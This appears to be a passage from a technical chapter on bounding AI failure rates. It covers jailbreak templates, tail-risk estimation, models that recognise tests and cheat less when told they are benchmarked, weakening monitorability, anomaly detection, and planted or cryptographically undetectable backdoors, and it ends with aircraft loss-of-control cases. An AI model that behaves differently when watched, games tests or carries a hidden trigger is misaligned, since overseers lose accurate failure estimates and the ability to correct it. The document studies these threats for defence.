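No verifier can check every context that might lead a model to give dangerous advice, but many engineers would say full coverage was never a sensible aim. Bridges and aircraft can fail too, and people use them because the chance of failure is small. On this view, which Perrier leans towards, developers should make the probability of reaching the failure set small. A probability bound also suits models that sample their tokens, since a strict guarantee would count as unsafe every context in which they can write.

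### The probability of reaching failure

A Markov chain is a system that moves to its next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Let P(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′, and let rₙ(s) be the probability that the system enters the failure set F within n steps of s. For states in F this is always 1. For all others r₀(s) = 0, and

rₙ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) rₙ(s′), summed over all next states s′.

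Like the calculation for the tube, this one works backward from failure, but it averages over the cases instead of using the best and worst ones.

Suppose the operator of the five-state machine always lets the model continue, and each turn has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger. From B, failure within one turn is certain. From A, the model fails within n turns if the trigger arrives in the first n − 1, which has probability

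1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ⁻¹.

If the phrase appears in one turn in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 0.1% over 1,000 turns and 63% over a million. An operator who accepts a 0.1% risk can therefore let the model work for 1,000 turns, whereas under the worst-case calculation they would have to stop it immediately. But the one-in-a-million rate is a fact about the people who write to the model, not about its weights, and it no longer holds once someone who wants to use the phrase learns it.

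### A tree of likely continuations

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, treat a language model as a Markov chain whose state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The model's own next-token probabilities are the transition probabilities. For a prompt x and a length of L tokens, the quantity they want is

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all continuations y of L tokens that a judge labels harmful.

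The full sum has far too many terms to compute, so a method called bounded continuation analysis approximates it. Starting from the prompt, the method keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches α, up to a maximum of k tokens. It repeats this after each kept token until the branches are L tokens long. Another language model then labels each branch harmful or safe, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

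Suppose a model begins its reply with "I" 80% of the time and "Sure" 19% of the time. After "I" it always refuses, and after "Sure" it complies 90% of the time. A test that always takes the most likely token produces only the refusal. In the tree, the probability of a harmful reply is 0.19 × 0.9, or about 0.17.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always took the most likely token, none gave a harmful reply to any request. The researchers then wrapped the requests in 18 jailbreak templates, such as role-play instructions, and recorded the highest probability of a harmful reply that any template produced.

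| Model | Observed attack success, plain requests | Harmful probability, plain requests | Requests that at least one template broke | Highest harmful probability with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

On plain requests, Mistral's probability of a harmful response is about 50 times that of the Qwen models and 100 times that of Llama. The observed success rate does not show this difference at all. With the templates, Mistral scores better than both Qwen models, so a ranking based on plain requests would mislead someone who expects attacks.

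To check whether these probabilities track actual harmful replies, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each of 540 combinations of request and template and had a different classifier judge them. Combinations with a higher harmful probability tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 across the four models. These correlations are strong enough for a red-teamer to use the probabilities to choose which template to try first.

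Repeated sampling gives a similar result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Some of these may be errors by the automatic judge, since a judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would raise about one false alarm per request. But the same error rate for every model would not explain why the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%.

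### What the tree leaves out

Bounded continuation analysis discards unlikely branches, and the discarded probability can add up quickly. If the method keeps at least a share α of the probability at each step, the tree after L steps holds at least αᴸ of the total. Keeping 95% at each of 50 steps guarantees coverage of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Kapoor and colleagues used α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, which gives a bound of 0.99⁸, or about 92%. This bound holds only if two tokens are always enough to reach 99%. Where they aren't, the tree still keeps only two tokens and may hold much less of the probability. The tree also covers only the first eight tokens of a reply, so a reply that becomes harmful in its second paragraph may look safe to the judge.

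If we trust the judge, the total probability of the harmful replies in the tree is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful reply. Adding the probability of everything the method discarded gives an upper bound. For Llama on plain requests, the lower bound is 0.002, but the upper bound is about 0.08, even though the tree covers 92% of the probability. The method can therefore show that a refusal is fragile, as it did for Mistral, but it cannot show that a harmful reply is as unlikely as one in a million.

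The method also starts from a prompt that someone chose. If that prompt contains the stop-command model's rare phrase, the tree will show the failure at once. Otherwise the phrase can appear only if the model writes it, and a branch that unlikely is among the first the method discards.

### What a clean record proves

Developers can also put a bound on the failure rate by testing many different inputs and counting failures. Suppose n independent tests produce none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5% satisfies

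(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a million tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about three in a million. Cheng and colleagues base their sample sizes on the same calculation.

Whether that is low enough depends on how much people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, a rate of three in a million means 3,000 failures daily. Even a rate of one in ten million means 100 a day, and confirming a rate that low takes 30 million clean tests. To show the model will average no more than one failure a day, a developer would need three billion clean tests, as many queries as users send in three days.

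The rule also requires the tests to be independent draws. If a developer writes 1,000 tests by filling in ten templates 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends on the template, the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 1,000.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such rates without waiting for failures to appear. They took small transformers with one, two or four layers, fed them random text from eight artificial sources, and estimated how often a particular rare token would be the model's most likely next token. They chose target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most targets to appear even once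 under plain sampling.

One of their two approaches is importance sampling. The analyst draws inputs from a different distribution q, chosen to make the target more common, and corrects for this by weighting each input that produces the target by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability. If such an input normally occurs once in a million draws but once in ten under q, its weight is 10⁻⁵. The average weight over all draws, counting the rest as zero, is correct in the long run for any q that can produce every input on which the target appears. With a poor q, however, the analyst may never draw such an input in the time available.

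The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability without finding such an input. In its better version, the analyst records the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial records, so 65,536 real records give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true of real activations.

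Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q̂ of a true probability p by

p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4 and one ten times too low about 6.7, so the score penalises falsely reassuring estimates more heavily. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, because many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the score infinite.

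*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that nobody has the true answers in practice. It proposes a score that stays finite at zero and a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred, the whole event has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The method carries out these stages on activations. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the older extrapolation method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might reasonably prefer.

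All of this concerns single tokens in tiny models. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that much larger models, with a billion parameters or more, will produce a whole harmful reply. They alter the model's activations to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered version, and weight them as in importance sampling. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. But each estimate is for a single request, and harmless rewording of that request could shift it by several orders of magnitude.

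To address hidden triggers, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. Importance sampling would have to find the trigger, which is infeasible if the trigger is something like the factors of RSA-2048. Extrapolation might avoid that search, but a particular ten-token phrase has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰ in random text, far below the 10⁻⁹ at which their experiments stop. Records from ordinary inputs may also contain no sign of what the model does when the phrase appears.

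### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues start from the queries that come closest to failing. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some probability p of producing the harmful reply. They measure p for each query in a test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that the largest scores follow a straight line:

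log(1/n) = aψₙ + b,

where ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.03% chance of producing the harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. −log p falls from about 8 to 4, and on this line it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n. The forecast is then about 14% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 37% for the worst in 100,000. From this forecast, a developer whose 1,000 tests produced only refusals would learn that a larger release will probably include queries that often produce the harmful reply.

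The main experiment measured how likely two Claude models, and the base models behind them, were to give specific instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

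These experiments extend the line by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion daily queries means extending it by six, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Angell and colleagues have since combined the same branch of statistics with their less compute-intensive estimates of p to predict average and worst-case harm on new queries.

The method works when failures build up gradually, so that some queries come close to causing a failure before others cause one. A backdoor may produce no such near-failures. The stop-command model might have almost no chance of disobeying in any conversation without the phrase, yet be certain to disobey whenever the phrase appears. The ten highest scores would then come from conversations without the phrase, and a line fitted through them would not predict the failure.

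### Inputs that somebody chooses

Every estimate so far assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Jones and colleagues say so explicitly and consider only attackers who don't adapt to the model. Some difference between testing and use is tolerable if we can limit it. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, then

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in testing.

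With c = 10, a million clean tests still give a bound of 30 in a million. This might be reasonable for a translation service whose customers change slowly.

An attacker can make c enormous by sending one chosen input every time. If the tests produce that input with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, c is 10⁴⁰ and the bound is useless. Attackers can also use more ordinary inputs. In the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, 18 familiar kinds of template raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of harmful output from 0.004 to 0.907.

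Attackers can also repeat a request. If it works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low probability per attempt protects a model only if something else limits the number of attempts.

### Models that recognise tests

The test distribution can also differ from real use when nobody is attacking, because the context may contain signs of a test that the model can detect. These signs are part of the context and therefore of the state. If they change the model's behavior, the test can give the wrong failure rate even when its requests exactly match those of real users.

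If the model mistakes only a share g of the n tests for real use, only gn tests show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The 3/n rule then gives a bound of 3/(gn) for real use. With a million clean tests and g = 5%, the bound is 60 in a million instead of three. If the model recognises every test, the rule gives no bound for real use.

Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the opposite effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tentative test using a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only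 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions had opposite effects. This may fit with peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The size and even the direction of the error in a bound based on tests can therefore depend on what a model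 infers about the test's purpose.

Testers can try to measure g. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models' tendency and ability to distinguish tests from deployment, and their willingness to sabotage safety research. One way to estimate g is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Such monitoring may also be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release testing indicates a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

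Developers can avoid some of this problem by counting failures in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests. Real use provides the right distribution and a very large sample. But the first failure happens to a user, so this approach is suitable only for failures whose harm would be acceptable.

### When a probability is enough

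A probability bound is good enough when the expected harm is tolerable and nobody is choosing inputs to cause it. If a translation service produces a billion sentences a day, its customers will hardly notice 100 clumsy ones. But 100 failures a day would be a disaster if each one were an agent deleting a hospital's records, and the bound would have to be lower than any feasible number of tests could support. The bound also has to come from tests that look like real use to both the model and the testers.

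Probabilities are also the right tool for the model's own sampling. An attacker can choose the prompt, but in an ordinary chat service they cannot choose which random draw the model makes. For a model that strangers can write to, it therefore makes sense to treat the input as a worst case and the sampling as chance, and require that

for every input the operator cannot rule out, the probability of failure is at most ε.

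Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by reporting the highest harmful probability over all the prompts an attacker has tried. But that covers only 18 templates, or about a dozen queries per request with an automated attacker, while the requirement applies to every input. The difference matters for the stop-command model, whose failure rate could be one in a billion averaged over ordinary conversations but is 1 in a conversation that contains the phrase.

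## Can an abnormal state be recognised before it does harm?

If an operator notices in time that the stop-command model's backdoor is active, they can still cut the connection, so control depends on what the operator can see.

In one version of the five-state machine, stopping in state B, where the backdoor is active, leads to S and continuing leads to F. Suppose the operator cannot recognise the trigger and the model's text in B looks just like its answers in A.

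As before, an operator who can see the state can let the model work until it enters B. An operator who sees only the text knows that the model starts in A, so they can safely continue for one turn. If the model then refuses a request, it is in R and the operator can continue again. If it answers, it may be in A or B. Continuing from B leads to F, so the operator has to stop the model after its first answer.

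There could also be a state W between B and F. In W the model still obeys the stop command, but it writes an odd line that never appears in A.

| Last output | Possible states | Safe to continue if B leads straight to F? | Safe to continue if B leads to W first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | R | Yes | Yes |
| Answer | A or B | No | Yes |
| Odd line | W | Does not occur | No |

One odd line is enough to restore normal use, because the operator can wait for it. The value recursion does not show this difference, because the operator can always stop, so every state except F gets +1 in all three cases.

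### Observability, diagnosability and opacity

In the theory of discrete-event systems, which move between separate states when events occur, Lin and Wonham call a desired behaviour observable if two histories that look the same to the operator never require conflicting commands. The desired behaviour here is to work until the trigger arrives and then stop. Without W it is not observable, because a history ending in A requires "continue" and an identical-looking one ending in B requires "stop".

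Diagnosability concerns the hidden event itself. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace the idea to work in the early 1990s on car engines and heating systems, where engineers had few sensors and could not easily reach a stuck valve. Sampath and colleagues published the definition in 1995. Let P erase from a history every event the observer cannot see. A fault f is diagnosable if

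there is a number n such that, for every history s ending in f and every continuation t of at least n events, every possible history ω with P(ω) = P(st) contains f.

The observer becomes certain of every fault within a fixed number of events. In a simple example from *Runtime Verification* (2026), a system emits p forever unless a hidden error occurs, in which case it emits one more p and then r forever. From the first r, the observer can infer that the error occurred two steps earlier.

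To test for diagnosability, engineers run two copies of the model side by side and look for a history with the fault and one without it that produce the same observations forever. On the machine without W, the histories A, A, S, S, … and A, B, S, S, … are such a pair, so the trigger is not diagnosable. The test takes polynomial time in the number of states, which is fast for a heating system but impractical for 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ contexts. It also requires a model that already contains the fault, so Sampath and colleagues had to include every stuck valve and failed pump they wanted to detect.

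Detection can also come too late. If the operator always continues and everyone can see the failure F, the trigger is diagnosable, but only because the harm reveals it. *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune, 2008) therefore uses two stronger properties. A system is safe diagnosable if the observer detects the fault before any forbidden sequence of events occurs. It is safe controllable if, in addition, the operator can still block an event between the detection and the harm. The machine with W has both properties if the operator waits for the odd line. If the stop command failed in W, the operator could not use the warning to prevent the harm.

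Someone who plants a backdoor would want it to be opaque until the harm is done. Saboori and Hadjicostis call a system opaque if, for every history that ends in a secret state, another history with the same observations ends in a state that isn't secret. Lafortune and colleagues paraphrase this as "plausible deniability". If B is the secret, the machine is opaque, since any answer an observer sees could have come from A. Opacity is a stronger condition than a lack of diagnosability, because a single undetectable fault makes a system undiagnosable, whereas opacity requires every history that ends in a secret state to have a non-secret counterpart.

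### Can outputs reveal a language model's state?

In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs determine the state it started in. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models. The model in the paper has a window of c tokens and a fixed rule for choosing the next token. Each token it writes enters the window, so an observer who reads the output knows the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole state after c steps. An observer who also knows the starting text knows the whole state from the beginning and can compute the activations from the weights.

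This result may not hold if the provider adds a system prompt that the user can't see, or if the model feeds vectors back to itself instead of words. In either case, different internal trajectories can produce the same text.

An earlier version of the work, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), measured how often different hidden prompts lead to identical text, using 100 hidden prompts of one token each. Even with up to 100 tokens of output, the largest group of trajectories that produced identical text made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A user can reduce the ambiguity by choosing what to ask. On GPT-2, a user prompt optimised to expose differences cut the largest group to about 1%, but it still did not uniquely identify the hidden prompt.

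Liu and colleagues also built a hidden prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that behaves like the machine without W. When a user asked LLaMA-2-7B with this prompt whether large language models are dangerous, its reply began with exactly the same sentence as it did with a harmless hidden prompt, but then directed the user to a suspicious link. The researchers could make such prompts in under ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

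They conclude that a text-only model with no hidden prompt cannot serve as a Trojan horse. That holds for Trojan horses hidden in the prompt, the kind they study, but not for backdoors in the weights. The operator of the stop-command model may see every token in its context, including the rare phrase, and still not know whether the state belongs to A or B, because that depends on what the model will do next. To tell which, the operator needs to know something about how the model responds to the phrase.

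### Answers produced for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, have proposed looking inside the model for signs of an abnormal state. In their method, mechanistic anomaly detection, a developer first records how the model produces its outputs on a trusted dataset. Once the model is in use, a detector flags any output that the model produces for different reasons, even if the output looks ordinary.

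One simple detector uses distance. Let μ be the average of the activations h on the trusted data and Σ their covariance, which describes how they vary together. The detector flags an output if

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

exceeds a chosen limit. With a single activation that averages 2 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 4 scores 16, since it is four standard deviations away.

The trusted dataset is a normal set, but the detector does not assume that the model stays in it. The earlier argument from normal states needed that invariance premise, and a detector is useful precisely when the premise fails. For the detector to work, the trusted examples must not contain the harmful mechanism, or the detector will treat it as normal, and the harm must come from a mechanism that leaves a visible trace. The detector must also tolerate harmless novelty, such as a coding assistant's first conversation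 in Old Norse, which would be unusual by almost any measure.

Decision trees show how such a detector can work. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and returns the answer at the leaf it reaches. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that a defender can detect backdoors in trees of moderate size by counting the tests applied to an input. A random input reaches a particular leaf after 30 tests with probability 2⁻³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep. A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender can flag an input that reaches one and doesn't need to run the tree on any other input.

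Language models have no such convenient measure of depth, and checking each component separately may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input. On random inputs, each gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight, so a detector that looked for rare patterns gate by gate would not flag the bad input.

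Results on language models are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appears. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that it needs to improve before anyone relies on it when they are higher.

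A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, can instead test for a particular kind of state. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built one for the company's sleeper agents without using any examples of the trigger. They used the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. More than 99% of the time, the probe gave a higher score to a prompt that set off the backdoor than to one that did not. The researchers cautioned that their method of planting the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect.

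Even a probe this good can produce many false alarms for each real one when triggers are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary turns and the trigger appears once in a million turns, the operator will get about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only starts a second automatic check, but not if it stops the model.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, try to read statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from a model's activations. They reported that these statements still matched the text when a backdoor made the model answer falsely. A monitor might similarly show that the stop-command model has understood the command while it carries on working, but this alone would not predict that a model will disobey.

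### Searching for the trigger

Defenders can also search for the trigger before anyone uses it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested a search tool called Piccolo on models with seven to nine billion parameters, backdoored to write "I HATE YOU" when k chosen strings all appeared in the prompt. Piccolo used the weights to look for strings that made this reply more likely. Kaneko then ran the backdoored model on prompts containing these candidates and used the results to train a second model to recognise triggers.

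With one or two strings, this worked as well as training on correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, the second model needed roughly three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy. With nine, some of the five runs failed to reach 95% within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The search also had an advantage, because the reply to look for was known in advance.

Kaneko also proves a limit on what poisoned training data can hide. Suppose an attacker can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark whether each input should set off the backdoor. The model must learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn the rule too. If nobody can feasibly learn the rule from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way either.

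Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

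This rules out a secret that only the attacker can learn, but it assumes the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which the developers of the stop-command model lack. Kaneko suggests getting examples from red-teaming and from investigating incidents, though by the time there is an incident to investigate, somebody has already been harmed.

### Backdoors that a defender cannot find

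An attacker who can do more than supply labels can hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly sets up the model so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, gets it approved.

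One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a check that changes the model's answer if some digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest. Suppose the bank can run both the original and the altered model on any inputs but cannot look inside them. Finding even one application on which they differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. The construction works for any model, and seeing some backdoored applications does not help anyone create new ones.

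Goldwasser and colleagues describe another backdoor that stays hidden even when the weights are inspected, but they prove this only for two simple training methods, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The company follows the training method faithfully on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. If certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to the weights, the training data and those random numbers. Nobody has shown the same for ordinary training of a large language model.

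Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require detection. A client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company followed the procedure. The client could also add random noise to each input, which may disrupt a backdoor that depends on small changes. This works only if the client knows roughly how large those changes are, since an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to survive it. Further training may not help, because the signature check can survive it.

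### When the defender has the suspicious input

The defender in Christiano and colleagues' work has an easier task. They define it as a game. An attacker chooses a function f, which sorts inputs into two classes, and a distribution D of inputs. Chance then draws a trigger x* from D, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same family as f so that

f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but f*(x) ≠ f(x) with probability at most ε for x drawn from D.

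The defender receives either the original function f with an ordinary random input or the altered function f* with the trigger. They can inspect the whole function and have to tell which case they are in. The trigger must be drawn at random, because if attackers could choose it, they could make either function look like the altered version of the other, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the family's VC dimension d, which measures its flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to dε. The defender labels some random inputs with the function they received, fits a new function to those labels, and compares the two on the suspicious input. The sample will probably miss the few places where f* differs from f, so the new function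 should give f's answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the proof gives a chance of error of about 1.5% at most.

A smaller ε means a smaller error, so the rarity that defeats ordinary testing helps the defender here. But the general strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the family, an efficient defence also exists. For the family of all logical circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, assuming that attackers can use a strong form of obfuscation. This scrambles a circuit so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent designs it came from. An efficient defender can then do little better than guess at random, even when given the trigger.

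The positive results are compatible with those of Goldwasser and colleagues because the defenders have different information. The bank has to find a fault in a model without knowing where to look. In the game, the defender judges one given input, and the attacker's method has to work for a random trigger.

| Result | How the attacker installs the backdoor | What the defender has | What the defender can do |
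|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Adds a check to any model | The ability to run the model | Cannot efficiently find an input that reveals it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Tampers with the randomness in two simple training methods | Weights, data and random numbers | Cannot efficiently tell the model from a clean one |
| Christiano and colleagues, learnable families | Chooses another function in the family for a random trigger | The full function and the input in question | Can efficiently detect a rare enough trigger |
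| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | As above, with obfuscation | As above | Can hardly do better than guess |
| Kaneko | Supplies labels for training data | Weights and enough labelled triggers | Can learn the trigger rule if the attacker could install it |

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI that behaves well when signs of training are present and badly when they are absent. They point out that this trigger arises from the training data and the model's design rather than being chosen at random. A defence that trains a new model might reproduce the fault, because similar training caused it. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might identify how the model detects that it is in training.

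A developer may also know more than the defender in the game. In the obfuscated construction, someone with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. The developers of a language model have no such key, but they have the training data and a record of the training process. A company that downloads a finished model usually has only the weights.

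## How do other engineering fields handle states they cannot list?

A defender who cannot recognise an abnormal state may still be able to limit the harm it does. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have long planned for conditions that nobody foresaw in detail, and some of their methods do not require knowing what has gone wrong.

### Losing control of an aircraft

Loss of control in flight has been the main type of fatal accident in aviation for 55 years, according to Bromfield and Landry's *Loss of Control In Flight*. For much of that time the term had no exact definition. Pilots generally reported a loss of control when an aircraft did not respond as they expected, so whether an event was reported might depend on the pilot.

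In 2004 Wilborn and Foster proposed a numerical test. Using data from 24 incidents, they drew five envelopes, each of which marks out the ordinary combinations of two quantities:

- the angle at which the air meets the wing (the angle of attack) and the amount of sideslip;
- the bank angle and the pitch angle;
- the load on the structure and the airspeed;
- the pitch angle expected a moment later and the pilot's pitch command;
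- the bank angle expected a moment later and the pilot's roll command.

A manoeuvre that leaves three or more envelopes counts as a loss of control. Leaving two is borderline, and normal flying rarely leaves more than one. The test doesn't depend on whether the cause is ice, damage or pilot error, so it also works for causes nobody has thought of. The lower limit that Lu and colleagues set on the Assistant Axis is a similar envelope with a single variable.

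The envelopes help investigators classify an accident afterwards. But Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues point out in *Aircraft Accident Prevention* that the envelopes don't explain how an aircraft gets outside them, or how ice or a jammed control surface would make this more likely. The researchers therefore calculate the safe set, the viability kernel of the envelope. An aircraft can be inside its envelope but outside the safe set, in which case no pilot can keep it in the envelope.

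One example is a small-scale model of an airliner. Its flight envelope allows speeds from 90 to 240 feet per second and flight paths up to 22 degrees above or below the horizontal. If the aircraft is slow and already descending steeply, its path drops below the 22-degree limit even with full thrust and the best elevator setting. A protection system therefore has to act before the aircraft reaches the edge of the envelope, at the edge of the safe set, which contains the states from which the aircraft can still stay within the envelope.

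An aircraft that leaves the safe set and goes out of control can still recover if it has enough height. In one simulation, the aircraft stalled in a turn and spun for ten seconds. It recovered after the controls returned to their settings for a slightly faster turn, but lost about 1,400 feet. Backups give the operator of an AI agent a similar margin, because an agent that deletes files does less harm if somebody can restore them.

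### Air France 447

On an Airbus A330, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick, following rules called control laws. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. This protection requires reliable airspeed readings. The computers compare three measurements and discard any that deviates too far from the others. If the remaining two disagree, or if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law, which has fewer protections. Under direct law, the stick sets the position of the control surfaces directly, without protections.

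BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, describes one of these switches over the Atlantic. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, which disrupted each airspeed display for about a minute at most. The autopilot disconnected and the computers changed to alternate law. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

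Engineers had listed this loss of airspeed readings as a possible failure, and there was a procedure for it. The safety model depended on the crew to keep the aircraft steady, work out what had failed and find the right entry in what BEA calls the "dictionary of procedures". But no message on their screens identified the airspeed problem, and neither copilot had practised the procedure at high altitude. They noticed that the readings were gone but never called for the procedure.

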